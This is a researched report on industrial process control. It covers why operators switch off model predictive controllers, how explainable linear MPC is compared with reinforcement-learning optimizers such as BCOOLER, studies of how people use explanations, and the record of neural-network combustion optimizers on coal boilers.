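These examples are small enough to work out by hand, but the controller on the catalytic cracker at the Burnaby refinery in British Columbia has 108 variables. According to Elnawawi and his co-authors, each has a measurement, a target and two limits, which makes more than 400 trends to follow. Engineers can inspect every equation in a linear controller of this size and still struggle to say why it made a particular move. Siang and O'Connor propose calculating, for each controlled variable (CV) at its limit, which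 free manipulated variable (MV) is mainly responsible for holding it there.

### The MPC Elucidator and later explanations

In *The MPC elucidator*, Guerlain, Jamieson and colleagues (2002) redesigned the operator's screens to address the problem. They began with a cognitive task analysis, a study of what people need to notice, work out and decide to do a job. They concluded that the existing screens, which spread tables of numbers over several pages, did not effectively help operators monitor, diagnose or control MPC.

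MIT OpenCourseWare's *Nuclear and Process Control Plants*, a lecture that uses the redesign as a case study, reproduces one of the old pages. The page covers a single CV, the bed temperature in a catalytic cracker's regenerator. Its dozens of entries include a current value of 579.3, a predicted value of 579.36, a "future" value of 579.38 and a steady-state value of 581.36. According to the lecture, a typical controller of the time had 20–30 CVs and six to eight MVs, so an operator would have needed about 30 such pages to see everything. Another page showed how strongly each MV affected each CV, which someone needs to know to trace an odd move to its cause. But according to *Multivariable Process Matrix Display and Methods Regarding Same* (2001), a patent document for a display of this kind, generally process engineers, not operators, used those tables frequently.

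The redesign replaced much of the text with an overview that gives each variable a small gauge. The gauge's shape shows whether the variable is near or past a limit, whether its valve is fully open or shut, and whether the controller is pushing it up or down to increase profit. The patent also describes an indicator that compares the number of MVs still available with the number of CVs at or beyond their limits. On the catalytic cracker where operators had gradually clamped most of the variables, an indicator like this would have shown that the optimizer had little room left to adjust the plant long before anyone switched it off.

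Guerlain and her co-authors concluded that good design can make MPC less complex to operate and easier to understand, but they did not claim in their summary that operators left the controller on for longer. They also had an interest in the result, since Honeywell owns a related 2005 patent that names Guerlain, Bullemer and Jamieson as the inventors. Later use did not settle whether operators would leave the controller on for longer. Elnawawi and his co-authors heard from industry contacts that plants had adopted the Elucidator less widely than expected, and they found many of the original problems still in commercial software two decades later.

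One industrial source connects displays with running time. *Building an Effective Operator Interface for Complex Apc Applications*, which covers the operator screens at ExxonMobil Chemical's ethylene plants, states that presenting key plant data effectively "will improve application service factor and performance". The reasoning is sensible, because operators trying to run a plant as full as possible want to know which limit is holding back production. But this is a prediction, and confirming it would require running times from before and after a change of screens.

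Explanations also take effort to absorb. *Advanced Applications in Process Control and Training Needs* cites Jamieson and Guerlain's 2000 study of refinery operators and MPC to support the point that operators must understand the controller's loops and that doing so takes mental effort. Operators are often busy with other tasks. In *Understanding your user*, ABB's researchers Husøy, Enkerud and Graven (2013) give the example of an operator filling a storage tank, starting up two wells and helping a colleague in the field test gas detectors while watching the rest of the plant. That operator would have little use for an explanation that takes five minutes to read.

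Naagarajan and colleagues tried to produce explanations in ordinary language. Their method combines a map of the physical relationships in the process, the limits the optimization ran into, and delayed effects found in past data. It then checks the leading explanation by recalculating what would have happened without the proposed cause, and a language model writes up the result. Experts each rated explanations for 26 scenarios, and the total of 155 ratings implies there were about six experts. Average ratings on a five-point scale were 3.43 for clarity, 3.29 for accuracy and 3.21 for trust, slightly above the midpoint.

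The experts rated written explanations without running a plant, so their ratings can't show whether anyone would have left the controller on. The explanations were also often wrong. On an automated measure of whether an explanation identified the true cause, the method scored 0.478 out of 1 for the greenhouse, against 0.311 for a standard technique. The method reached about 0.88 only after two or three days of calibration for each application. An operator who acted on a wrong explanation could leave a faulty controller running.

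### What operators do when they take over

Husøy and his co-authors watched operators at work at five oil and gas sites in Norway and India: an offshore rig, three gas-processing plants and a refinery. Two or three researchers spent three or four days at each site. Several times, they saw operators switch to manual, steer the process back to a more stable state, and then hand control back to MPC. The researchers thought the operators were clearly uncomfortable with what MPC was doing and distrusted it because it is hard to understand.

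The observation is valuable because it records actual takeovers, but they could have more than one explanation. The researchers give no count and do not say whether MPC's moves were correct. If the process was already unstable, the operators may have understood the controller well enough and judged that they could do better. They also handed control back, which suggests that they did not reject the controller altogether. Still, the researchers write that operators can have trouble understanding even a modern screen, and may therefore switch to manual instead of adjusting the controller's parameters.

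Krebsbach and Musliner, who observed operators at more than five refineries, write that operators typically turn advanced control off in an abnormal situation because the situation violates the assumptions behind it and quickly makes it inappropriate. The operators then follow their procedures. A minor incident can set off dozens of alarms and require anything from one corrective action to hundreds over several hours. With the controllers the researchers saw, an operator who wanted to take back one part of the job had to take back all of it. Better explanations would not prevent these switch-offs, because an operator who knew exactly which assumption had failed would have a stronger reason to switch the controller off.

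A controlled experiment could separate these accounts, and researchers have built the facilities for one. Lindscheid, Bremer and colleagues (2016), in *A Test Environment to Evaluate the Integration of Operators*, connected a simulated chemical process to nonlinear MPC, which uses a model whose outputs need not change in proportion to its inputs. They added a mock control room and a tool for quickly building new screens. They wanted to study trust experimentally because operators sometimes switch off all or part of an advanced controller after a while. The paper presents the environment but no findings about how operators behave in it.

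Ranjan and Kaisare's testbed at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras is better suited to recording a switch-off. It simulates two reactors and a separator, with nine measurements and nine valves. The reactors turn a raw material into the desired product, but at high temperatures the product turns into an unwanted one. MPC controls the product's composition by changing the temperature setpoints of basic loops, as it would in a plant. The researchers can introduce disturbances and equipment failures while the software logs every keystroke, mouse movement and click, and they can add eye trackers or brain-activity sensors. In their summary for a 2020 conference, they promise observations of how different people interact with the system but don't report how often anyone switched MPC off. They built the testbed because they found few studies that tried to quantify operators' difficulties with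 MPC.

*Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (2024) reports a newer experiment in which RL served only as an adviser. Participants ran a simulated formaldehyde plant, one group with AI support and the other without. For the supported group, a probabilistic model predicted failures and identified the root cause before the alarm, and an RL system suggested the exact value to enter. Participants entered the values by hand, so they had no closed-loop optimizer to switch off. This design can show whether people follow advice, which is a different decision from interrupting a controller that is already acting.

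Older laboratory studies of takeovers focused on trust. *Human Trust-based Feedback Control* (2020) cites Muir and Moray's 1996 experiments on trust and human intervention in a process simulation, and Lee and Moray's 1994 study of trust, self-confidence and how operators adapt to automation. Including self-confidence is useful because an operator who understands a controller may still expect to do better by hand.

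### Better understanding does not always mean longer use

Forbes and his co-authors recommend showing operators where MPC expects to take the process, highlighting the limits that keep a CV off target, and discussing examples like the paper machine. They expect an operator who understands MPC to keep it running, but also to recognise when it is underperforming. Those two effects pull the service factor in opposite directions:

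switch-offs = (correct moves × share that prompt a switch-off) + (wrong moves × share that prompt a switch-off)

Suppose operators see 100 puzzling moves a year and, without explanations, switch the controller off after half of them, whether the moves are right or wrong. With good explanations, they switch it off after 10% of the correct moves and 90% of the wrong ones. If the controller is well maintained and 80 of the moves are correct, switch-offs fall from 50 to 26 a year. If its model is outdated and 20 are correct, they rise from 50 to 74. Operators make better decisions in both cases, but the service factor would probably get worse in the second.

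*Digital Twins in Biopharmaceutical Manufacturing* describes a similar result from a study of a battery system. Operators often noticed that the model's predictions did not match the battery's actual condition, and they trusted the model less as a result. The review suggests that they may not have known the model's limitations and that longer experience might have raised their trust. They may also have been right to trust it less.

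The nearest thing to evidence on actual use comes from Saudi Aramco staff who co-wrote the 2015 paper. They saw "clearly superior" use of MPC at facilities where operators attended basic MPC training and communicated well with engineers. They give no figures, and the comparison can't show whether operators used MPC more because they understood it better. Where operators and engineers talk regularly, engineers probably also hear about a sticking valve or a bad limit sooner and fix it, which might itself increase use. A site that sends its operators on courses may also have better staffing in general.

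### How much of the record opacity could explain

The running-time averages don't rule out opacity as a major reason operators switch controllers off. If an operator who can't explain MPC's moves switches it off halfway through a 12-hour shift, on average, and leaves it off until the shift ends, it is off for six hours each time. A controller at the Shell survey's average, off for 1,120 of 8,000 hours, would have to be switched off this way about 187 times a year, or once every 1.8 days, to account for all its lost time. At the ethylene plants' average, it would take about 307 times a year, or close to once a day. That is possible with a badly understood controller, but it seems too frequent to be typical of companies with specialists to train the operators and investigate complaints.

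Opacity explains the slower decline over a controller's first two or three years less well. Operators should grow more familiar with a controller's moves over that time, unless crews change or its limits tighten. Worn equipment, outdated models and departing engineers explain the timing better. Opacity may still make the decline worse, because an operator who can't tell a wrong move from a strange but correct one can't report the fault precisely, so engineers take longer to find it.

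Unexplained moves seem to cause some of the short switch-offs during normal running, perhaps many at plants with little training, but to directly cause only a small part of the long outages. No available figures allow a more precise estimate. The other main explanations for the short switch-offs are upsets that the controller was not designed for, moves that really are wrong, and operators' confidence in their own skill. Another is how plants set up their controls. Elnawawi and his co-authors note that companies place MPC above the basic loops partly so that operators are free to turn it off if it behaves erratically.

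Plants could distinguish some of these causes with records they already keep, if those records show when each switch-off happened and who did it. If operators switch the controller off mainly because they cannot explain its moves, switch-offs should cluster after large or unusual moves while the plant is otherwise steady, and crews trained in how MPC works should switch it off less often than untrained crews on the same controller. If upsets are the main cause, switch-offs should follow alarms, and the training should make little difference.

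## Are a reinforcement-learning optimizer's moves harder to explain than those of linear MPC?

An operator who sees an odd move may want to know why the controller made it, which limit is constraining the controller, what it will do next, and what would change its choice. Engineers can calculate all four answers for linear model predictive control (MPC), although this can take days on a large unit. A reinforcement-learning (RL) optimizer's moves are much harder to explain if a neural network turns measurements directly into setpoints, because the network has no explicit limits or forecasts to display. If the optimizer instead predicts the results of many possible moves and picks the best, operators can get most of these answers, but it is still hard to find out why its networks made those predictions.

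### How linear MPC arrives at a move

Industrial linear MPC usually works in two stages, as Elnawawi and colleagues describe. First, a linear program, an optimization in which every cost and limit is a straight-line function of the variables, calculates where the plant should settle. A second calculation then works out the moves that will take it there.

The linear program looks for the changes in the manipulated variables (MVs) that

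minimize *c1* Δ*MV1* + *c2* Δ*MV2* + …

while every MV and every controlled variable (CV) stays within its limits. Each *c* is the cost of raising an MV by one unit, and it is negative if raising the MV earns money. The controller predicts each CV from the MVs:

Δ*CVj* = *k1j* Δ*MV1* + *k2j* Δ*MV2* + …

The gain *kij* is how much CV *j* eventually changes when MV *i* rises by one unit. The gains form the gain matrix, which has a row for each CV and a column for each MV.

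An invented distillation column shows how much an engineer can learn from this calculation. The controller can change the feed and the reflux, and the gains are:

| | Feed up by 1 | Reflux up by 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Differential pressure | +2 | +1 |
| Steam use | +1 | +1 |

An extra unit of feed earns 3, and an extra unit of reflux earns 2 by making the product purer. Differential pressure can rise by 5 before reaching its limit, and steam use can rise by 3. If neither MV reaches its own limit, the most profitable solution raises feed by 2 and reflux by 1, which brings both differential pressure and steam use to their limits.

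To find out what would change these targets, engineers can turn the calculation around. Let *D* be the room left for differential pressure and *S* the room left for steam. As long as both limits bind:

Δ*feed* = *D* − *S*

Δ*reflux* = 2*S* − *D*

For larger controllers, engineers do this by partial pivoting. They sort the gain matrix so that the free MVs and the CVs at their limits form a square block, then invert the block. On the small column, it gives some surprising answers:

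| Situation | *D* | *S* | Feed | Reflux | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original limits | 5 | 3 | +2 | +1 | 8 |
| One more unit of steam available | 5 | 4 | +1 | +3 | 9 |
| Differential-pressure limit lowered by 3 | 2 | 3 | −1 | +4 | 5 |

The extra steam lowers the feed target, because the controller uses the steam for reflux and has to reduce feed to stay within the differential-pressure limit. An operator might expect the target to rise, since more feed requires more steam. If someone lowers the differential-pressure limit, the controller cuts the feed below its present level. Elnawawi and colleagues warn that pivoted gains can have the opposite sign from the original ones, and report that engineers typically spend significant time checking for such effects before a controller goes into service.

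The second stage produces a move plan, a series of future MV moves that balances getting close to the targets against keeping the moves gradual. The operator's screen can show this plan alongside the predicted path of each CV. The controller recalculates after each move, so it will follow the plan shown only if conditions and limits stay the same.

The same arithmetic applies to large controllers, but it soon becomes too much to do by hand. The catalytic cracker at the Burnaby refinery has 44 inputs (MVs and measured disturbances) and 64 CVs, so its matrix has 2,816 entries. Many are zero, but any entry that links a free MV to a CV at its limit can affect the answer. If 12 MVs were free, engineers would have to invert a 12-by-12 block of gains, and the block changes whenever a limit starts or stops binding. According to Elnawawi and colleagues, engineers at many companies have built their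 own spreadsheets for this work.

The set of active limits can also change often. Tran, Varvarezos and Nasir (2005), in *The importance of first-principles, model-based steady-state gain calculations*, describe three MPC controllers at a Petronas refinery in Malaysia, where nobody could know in advance which limits would be active. The gains the controllers used to estimate product quality came from a distillation model with over 100,000 variables and equations. An operator could look up the gain between a temperature and diesel quality, but could not realistically check why it had that value.

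When the feed target dropped at Burnaby, Elnawawi and colleagues had about 32 hours of one-minute data to search for the cause. They proposed keeping only the variables whose limits had started or stopped binding, grouping those by when they changed, and then using the gain matrix and knowledge of the process to find the likely cause. They can then use the linear model to check the result exactly.

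### What a policy network leaves out

A policy network calculates the setpoints directly from the measurements. Bezold, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *Trustworthy and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Energy-Efficient Process Control*, trained one for three 30-kilowatt compressors at a tool factory. Its inputs are the air pressure, a forecast of demand over the next few seconds and the current output of each compressor. The network has two layers of 128 neurons and a component that carries information forward in time. Fully connecting two 128-neuron layers takes 16,384 weights, and an engineer can't read a pressure limit or a gain from any one of them.

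The researchers built their preferences into the reward used for training:

reward = −(energy cost + pressure penalty + switching penalty)

pressure penalty = *α* × max(0, pressure ÷ reference pressure − 1)

Here *α* sets how heavily excess pressure counts. The trained network doesn't use this formula to choose its moves. If it keeps the pressure well below the limit, the reason could be the penalty, the price of electricity or a quirk of training, and an engineer can't tell which from the weights. Changing the pressure limit may require retraining the network, unless the limit was one of its inputs. The network also produces only the next move, so finding out what it would do over the next hour requires running it in a simulator.

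RL can also produce policies that people can read directly, including rules, decision trees and equations. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2025) covers 54 papers on such policies and another 34 on training a readable model to imitate an opaque policy. An imitation is useful only where it matches the original, and it may not match on the unusual moves that operators are most likely to ask about.

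### How BCOOLER searches for a move

*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes BCOOLER, a system with a different design that DeepMind, Google and the building-equipment company Trane used to cool two groups of buildings. BCOOLER controls chiller plants, which cool water for air conditioning and release the heat outdoors, often through cooling towers. Its 12 actions include setting water temperatures and a flow rate, and choosing how many pumps and towers to run.

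BCOOLER uses ten neural networks, trained on records from the plant, to predict what will happen after each possible action. They predict the average power use over the next 15 minutes and the highest or lowest value that each of 24 constrained measurements will reach. The networks have the same structure, but they started from different random weights and were trained on the data in different orders. The engineers treat the spread of the networks' predictions as a measure of uncertainty.

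Every five minutes, BCOOLER goes through these steps:

1. It reads 50 measurements, such as temperatures, flows and whether equipment is running.
2. It generates up to about 100,000 candidate combinations of the 12 actions. All of them satisfy the 59 constraints on the actions themselves, and most stay close to the current settings.
3. The ten networks predict the energy use and the constrained measurements for each candidate, giving an average *μ* and a spread *σ* for each prediction.
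4. It removes every candidate that comes too close to a limit *u*. For an upper limit, that means any candidate for which *μc* + *ασc* > *u*, where *c* stands for the constrained measurement.
5. From the remaining candidates, it normally chooses the one with the lowest *μE* + *ασE*, where *E* stands for energy.

In the live system *α* was 1, so the safety margin was one standard deviation of the networks' predictions. The search did not set the number of chillers. Engineers wrote separate rules for that because a chiller could switch on and off at most once in two hours, much longer than the 15-minute forecast.

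Three invented candidates show how the selection works when the supply water must stay at or below 45°F:

| Candidate | Predicted power (kW) | Highest predicted temperature (°F) | Temperature plus margin | Power plus margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 500 ± 10 | 44.0 ± 0.5 | 44.5 | 510 |
| B | 480 ± 40 | 44.2 ± 0.5 | 44.7 | 520 |
| C | 470 ± 10 | 44.6 ± 0.6 | 45.2 | 480 |

BCOOLER would remove C, then choose A over B. Engineers could tell the operator that C would probably have used the least energy but came too close to the temperature limit, and that B was predicted to use less energy than A, but with much less certainty. Raising the limit to 45.5°F would change the choice to C. The software could produce these specific answers by sorting the candidates it has already scored.

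BCOOLER explores on 5% of its decisions instead of choosing the candidate with the lowest score. It picks at random from the candidates that pass the limits, with a preference for low values of *μE* − *ασE*. Uncertainty now counts in a candidate's favour, because trying it would provide more informative training data for the networks. At 288 decisions a day, BCOOLER makes about 14 exploratory moves. An operator might see no immediate benefit from one of them, and the correct explanation would be that the system was collecting data. Linear MPC doesn't normally make exploratory moves outside the tests that engineers run to build its model.

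The 15-minute forecast was partly a choice made for the people running the buildings. Many RL methods add up all future rewards but give later ones less weight:

*r0* + *γr1* + *γ²r2* + …, where *γ* is less than 1

Luo and colleagues used an average over a fixed period instead of the usual discounted sum because facility managers would find it easier to understand. They also had technical reasons, including the difficulty of predicting highest and lowest values with a discounted sum. An operator can compare "average power over the next 15 minutes" with a meter, which isn't possible with a discounted sum. The forecast is still less informative than MPC's move plan because it doesn't include a sequence of future actions.

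The team chose a search over a policy network partly because of the constraints. With a network, they would have had to adjust the reward until the outputs satisfied every constraint, whereas a search can discard candidates that violate one. Writing the constraints down was also hard. The facility managers could recognise an unacceptable situation, but they had never had to list every rule in mathematical form. One temperature limit combined two minimums, a maximum and a sliding scale that depended on other measurements, so telling an operator that it had ruled out a candidate wouldn't explain much.

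Sometimes the constraints conflicted and left no candidate actions, so BCOOLER handed control back to the building's ordinary rules. Engineers could then look for the conflicting limits. They also compared BCOOLER's decisions with those of the rules, and several times found that a constraint was blocking an action that the rules had taken and BCOOLER would otherwise have chosen. They worked with Trane to relax these constraints. Seeing the reasons for a move helped them correct the controller, which would have been harder with a policy network.

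### What the live tests showed

Luo and colleagues tested BCOOLER for three months at each of two sites, a university and a mixed-use site with a shopping centre, restaurants, apartments and a clinic. They generally alternated daily between BCOOLER and Trane's rule-based controller. They excluded the two hours after each changeover and compared hours with similar outdoor temperatures and cooling loads. BCOOLER used about 9% less energy at one site and 13% less at the other, and violated the constraints on measurements about as often as Trane's controller did.

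These are strong results for an RL system on real equipment, although the researchers worked for the companies that built it. Trane had tuned its rules before the test, so the savings over an average chiller plant might be larger. But the test compared BCOOLER only with fixed rules, so it doesn't show how BCOOLER would compare with well-maintained MPC. The savings were greatest in cool weather and at low loads, when the equipment had spare capacity and there were more ways to run it.

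Some of BCOOLER's moves had explanations that its engineers could check against physics. It often ran the cooling towers harder than the rules did, which used more power there but saved more in the chillers by supplying them with colder water. It also set a chiller to 47°F although the supply water limit was 45°F. The chiller's own sensor read 2°F higher than the main supply sensor, so the water would reach the buildings at 45°F. An operator who saw only the setpoint might reasonably have taken it for an error and switched BCOOLER off. The predicted temperature at the main sensor would have shown that the move was acceptable.

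But the predictions themselves can be wrong in ways that are hard to see. The early networks often ignored the actions and based their forecasts on the current measurements alone. The old rules had kept many settings constant, so the networks could predict energy use accurately without learning what the settings did. If changing the actions doesn't change a forecast, every candidate gets the same score:

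*μE*(measurements, action A) = *μE*(measurements, action B)

In practice, small random differences would determine which candidate BCOOLER chose. A message that it had picked the candidate with the lowest predicted energy would be true but would give an operator false confidence in the move.

The engineers found the problem by changing one action at a time and comparing the predicted effect with what they expected from physics and past data. For example, running two chillers should use more energy than running one when the load is low, but less when it is high. To fix the networks, the engineers cut the measurements from 176 to 50 and used different inputs for different predictions. They also trained only on data from BCOOLER's own operation, although they had about ten times as much from the old rules. Some changes increased the average prediction error, but the engineers accepted this because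 the predictions now responded properly to the actions. They came to decide whether to use a new model mainly by its combined score on these tests. The same check is much easier with a linear gain matrix, because a gain of zero or the wrong sign is visible in the table.

The comparison below covers what engineers could show an operator, assuming they built the screens for it:

| Operator's question | Linear MPC | BCOOLER's search | Policy network |
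|---|---|---|---|
| Why this move? | The costs, gains and limits account for it exactly | It had the best score of the remaining candidates, except when exploring | The weights give no readable reason |
| Which limit is binding? | The steady-state solution lists the binding limits | The limits that removed better-scoring candidates | Limits may have affected only the training |
| What will it do next? | The move plan shows future moves | The forecast covers 15 minutes but no future moves | A simulator has to run the policy forward |
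| What would change the move? | Recalculate with different limits or costs | Filter and score the candidates again | Try different inputs, or retrain for a new limit |

### What explanation methods add

Researchers in explainable RL try to fill the gaps in the last column. Bezold and colleagues tried three methods on their compressor policy. First, they held the pressure fixed and increased the forecast demand to see how the setpoints responded. At lower pressures, the policy raised the compressors' output as forecast demand rose. The increase was smooth with one compressor but came in jumps with three, as further machines started. Engineers could chart these curves for operators to check against their own experience.

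They also calculated, for each input, how much the policy's setpoints change when that input changes slightly. Pressure had the most influence on average across 800 random situations. Such averages help engineers check a policy in general but do little to explain a particular move.

The third method, SHAP, divides the credit for one decision among the inputs. It calculates how the output changes as each input becomes known, then averages over every order in which the inputs could be added. Suppose a compressor policy's typical output is 0.5. Knowing only the pressure raises it to 0.7, knowing only the demand forecast raises it to 0.6, and knowing both raises it to 0.9. The two shares are:

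pressure = ½ × [(0.7 − 0.5) + (0.9 − 0.6)] = 0.25

forecast = ½ × [(0.6 − 0.5) + (0.9 − 0.7)] = 0.15

The SHAP values add up to 0.4, the difference between the typical output and this one. From them, an operator would learn that the pressure mattered more than the forecast, but not which limit was close or what would have happened with a different setpoint. In this study, SHAP explained only the total of all the compressors' setpoints, so an operator could not have used it to learn why the policy started one compressor and not another.

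The methods did not always agree. With three compressors and three forecast values, SHAP ranked one compressor's current output above the first forecast value, while the sensitivity analysis ranked the forecast value higher. The two methods measure different things, so both rankings can be correct, but an operator who saw both might not know which to use. When Bezold and colleagues applied SHAP to a policy after only five rounds of training, it ranked a compressor's output above the pressure. They concluded that such explanations are meaningful only for a well-trained policy. But SHAP may have correctly described a bad policy, in which case the odd ranking would be a useful warning to an engineer who knew that pressure should come first.

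In the compressor study, Bezold and colleagues trained the policy in a simulation and compared it with the factory's existing controller using recorded data. The comparison suggested an energy saving of about 4% on a representative day. The study did not involve operators or test the policy in live control.

In *TalkToAgent*, Kim, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained an RL controller to hold the water levels in four connected, simulated tanks by adjusting two pumps, and let people ask about its actions in ordinary language. A language model classifies each question, runs a suitable analysis and writes up the result. It uses a version of SHAP for "why" questions. For "what if" questions, it reruns the simulation with a different action or controller and compares the results.

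In one example, the water level in a tank first moved in the wrong direction after a setpoint change. The researchers simulated the opposite control move and found that it would fix the problem in that tank but make it worse in another, because the pumps affect both. An operator who would have preferred a different move could use a comparison like this to decide whether to intervene.

Such answers depend on a good simulator. Luo and colleagues had no simulator accurate enough for their chiller plants, and the same may be true of many industrial units. Kim and colleagues report that their best version chose the right type of analysis for 97.5% of 90 test questions, but that figure doesn't measure whether the explanations were correct or helpful, which the researchers judged themselves. Like Naagarajan and colleagues' written explanations of MPC, these explanations can be fluent and still be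 wrong about the cause.

### Tests with people

Only 55 of the 238 papers on explainable RL that Saulières examined (23%) tested their method with users. Saulières also counts 176 works that explain a policy as a whole, 90 that explain single actions and only 13 that explain a sequence of events. An operator deciding whether to take over often needs to understand a sequence, because a move that looks wrong now may make sense ten minutes later.

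The studies most like control-room work tested AI advice. *Managing the unexpected* (2025) reports on 92 participants, mostly master's students in chemical engineering, in four groups with different kinds of support, including an AI system for one group. They worked in a simulated plant like the one in *Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support*. Neither study shows whether experienced operators would leave an RL optimizer running longer if it came with explanations. Luo and colleagues worked closely with facility managers on real plants, but they don't report testing how well the managers understood BCOOLER's moves.

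Explanations can mislead people, at least in simpler settings. Towers, Du and colleagues (*A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, 2025) trained RL players of the video game Ms. Pacman to pursue four different goals, such as eating dots or losing a life quickly. They gave 100 people recruited online four kinds of explanation and asked them to identify the player's goal, which they would get right 25% of the time by guessing.

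| Explanation | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Video of the player's behaviour in a similar situation | 53.0% |
| Forecast of future rewards | 34.9% |
| Description of the next action | 28.7% |
| Image highlighting what influenced the next action | 22.5% |

With the highlighted images, the most common answer was wrong for every goal, probably because people and the network relied on different parts of the screen. Participants were generally overconfident, and how well they thought they understood an explanation did not correlate with their accuracy. When the explanations described the next action, more confident answers were less accurate. If operators react the same way, asking them whether an explanation is clear would be a poor test of whether it helps them.

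The two explanations about the future did best, which gives some support to showing operators a move plan or a simulation. The comparison is rough, because the participants were members of the public playing a guessing game, and a goal that lasts the whole game is easier to see in a video than in a single action. Operators would notice some explanations that contradict what they know about their plant.

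Other results are more encouraging. In *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025), participants predicted an RL agent's next action, read an explanation and then predicted again. With a language model's explanations, based on the agent's observed behaviour, the odds of a correct prediction were 4 to 18 times as high as with no explanation or with simpler ones. There was no significant difference from explanations written by human experts. The participants knew nothing about the agent's behaviour beforehand, so they had more to gain from an explanation than an operator who has watched the same controller for months.

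*Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) recommends tests of this kind, in which people predict an agent's next action or identify its goal, because their answers can be checked. A test for a plant optimizer would also have to include wrong moves. An operator who can predict that BCOOLER will set a chiller to 47°F still needs to know whether the sensor really reads 2°F too high or the networks are wrong.

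## What happened when neural networks ran power-station boilers?

Neural networks have adjusted boilers at coal-fired power stations in closed loop since the 1990s, which makes these systems the closest precedent for reinforcement-learning (RL) optimizers. The usual design resembles BCOOLER's: networks predict the results of possible moves, and a search picks the best one. By 2005, US utilities had stopped using more than half of the optimizers they had installed on coal units. Operators' dislike of the frequent changes was only one of many reasons. A later system, with close support from its developers, reached a service factor of 86% at the end of a two-year trial. Nothing in this record shows that operators gave up on neural networks sooner than on model predictive control (MPC).

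### How a combustion optimizer adjusts a boiler

Air enters a large coal boiler through dozens of dampers. Operators choose how many megawatts to produce, and the distributed control system (DCS) sets the total coal and air using the boiler designer's curves. The curves leave a lot of freedom in how to spread the coal and air around the furnace. That distribution changes the flame's temperature and the oxygen around it, which affect the boiler's efficiency and how much nitrogen oxide (NOx) pollution it emits.

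Too little air in a boiler sharply raises carbon monoxide, while too much raises NOx and lowers efficiency. Power Magazine's *Combustion Optimization to Improve Heat Rate and Lower NOx*, an article by engineers from Siemens and a plant owner, explains that operators usually keep to a "comfort zone" with extra air because they can't keep adjusting every setting as the load and the coal change. An optimizer can run the boiler closer to the point where carbon monoxide rises, so, like MPC, it may leave an operator who takes over with less margin.

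The optimizer leaves the DCS curves in place and adds a small correction, called a bias, to each setting:

setpoint = value from the DCS curve + bias

If the curve sets a damper at 40% open and the bias is 3 percentage points, the damper opens to 43%. With the Siemens system, the operator can go back to the DCS value at any time.

James, McDermott and colleagues (2008), in *Demonstration of Integrated Optimization Software at the Baldwin Energy Complex*, describe how the supplier NeuCo chose the biases. Its networks learned from plant data to predict NOx and heat rate, the fuel energy a unit needs for each kilowatt-hour. An optimizer then looked for the biases with the lowest total cost, which in simplified form is:

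cost = *p* × predicted NOx + *q* × predicted heat rate

Here *p* and *q* convert each result to a money value. On a typical unit, the software adjusts 25 to 50 biases in small steps every few minutes, whereas operators had mostly left them unchanged for a whole shift.

The best direction for one damper can depend on the position of another. Suppose two dampers can each move from 0 (no bias) to 1 (full bias), and that:

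NOx = 100 − 4*a* − 4*b* + 6*ab*

Moving *b* from 0 to 1 lowers NOx from 100 to 96 when *a* is 0, but raises it from 96 to 98 when *a* is 1. An operator who saw the optimizer open damper *b* in the morning and close it in the afternoon might suspect a fault, even though both moves were right. In a linear model, *b* would have the same effect on NOx whatever the value of *a*, and an engineer could look it up in the gain matrix.

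NeuCo's software also experimented on the boiler to learn about settings that operators had rarely changed. It moved one bias and waited for the boiler to settle. If NOx fell, it kept the change, and if not, it tried the other direction. After testing every bias, it moved them all together in the directions that had helped. James and colleagues show one damper move that lowered NOx and another that left it unchanged or raised it. As with BCOOLER's exploratory moves, an operator could be right that a particular move didn't help but wrong to conclude that the optimizer had failed.

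NeuCo's software gave operators some explanation of what it was doing. Its main screen listed the settings the optimizer had just changed, the size of each change, and the current weight on each objective. On another screen, users could select a change in a variable such as NOx and see a ranking of the inputs that had caused it, according to the networks.

### From advice to closed loop

GNOCIS, the Generic NOx Control Intelligent System, at first gave operators advice. Its developers tried it on Gaston Unit 4, a 270-megawatt boiler in Alabama, with no immediate plans to run it in closed loop. They put more effort into informative screens than into automatic checks on the recommendations, since an operator would review each one. The main screen showed the best settings for the coal mills then in use, and what the optimizer would recommend with a better combination of mills. Operators could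 also remove any parameter from the optimization, much as they can drop a manipulated variable (MV) from MPC.

During the trial, the developers decided that closed-loop control would give better results and be easier to use, so they added it as an option. In early closed-loop tests, efficiency rose by nearly 0.4 percentage points, even though they left the boiler's excess oxygen out of the optimization.

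Advice was hard to sustain partly because of the workload. A system that recommended changes to 25 biases every five minutes would give an operator 300 values an hour to consider. The operator could check each one and do little else, approve them in batches without much thought, or ignore them.

NeuSIGHT, from the supplier Pegasus, also began by advising operators, on units of 146 to 800 megawatts, and several sites then moved to closed loop, according to the company's 1998 conference paper, *Neural network-based combustion optimization reduces NOx emissions while improving performance*. Pegasus reported NOx reductions of up to 60%. That was probably exceptional, because *Power Plant Optimization Industry Experience*, a 2005 review for EPRI, the US power industry's research institute, puts the usual range at 5–35%. It adds that reductions above 25% often came from boilers that nobody had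 tuned properly beforehand.

### How many optimizers survived to 2005

EPRI also estimated that utilities had installed optimizers on 280–300 US coal units and were still using them on 100–130, or 35–45%. Although this estimate is an extrapolation from 15 utilities with about 100 units between them, it is still the best evidence on continued use because it includes plants that stopped using their optimizers.

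| Software | Installations | Still in use in 2005 |
|---|---|---|
| Ultramax | About 65 | None |
| GNOCIS | About 20 | 1 |
| Pavilion | Not given | About half |
| NeuCo and Pegasus | More than 100 and about 70 | 50–70% |
| All optimizers on US coal units | 280–300 | 100–130 |

EPRI had helped pay for GNOCIS, so it had no obvious reason to exaggerate that system's decline. Ultramax did not use neural networks, and excluding its 65 installations from the total would raise the share still in use to roughly 43–60%.

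Every optimizer still in use ran in closed loop. Ultramax never had, and EPRI explains that it stopped operating as soon as plant engineers stopped using it. But closed-loop operation may not be why the others survived. Ultramax's supplier had also ceased to exist, and plants that could run an optimizer in closed loop may have had newer controls and more engineers. GNOCIS almost disappeared even though it could run in closed loop.

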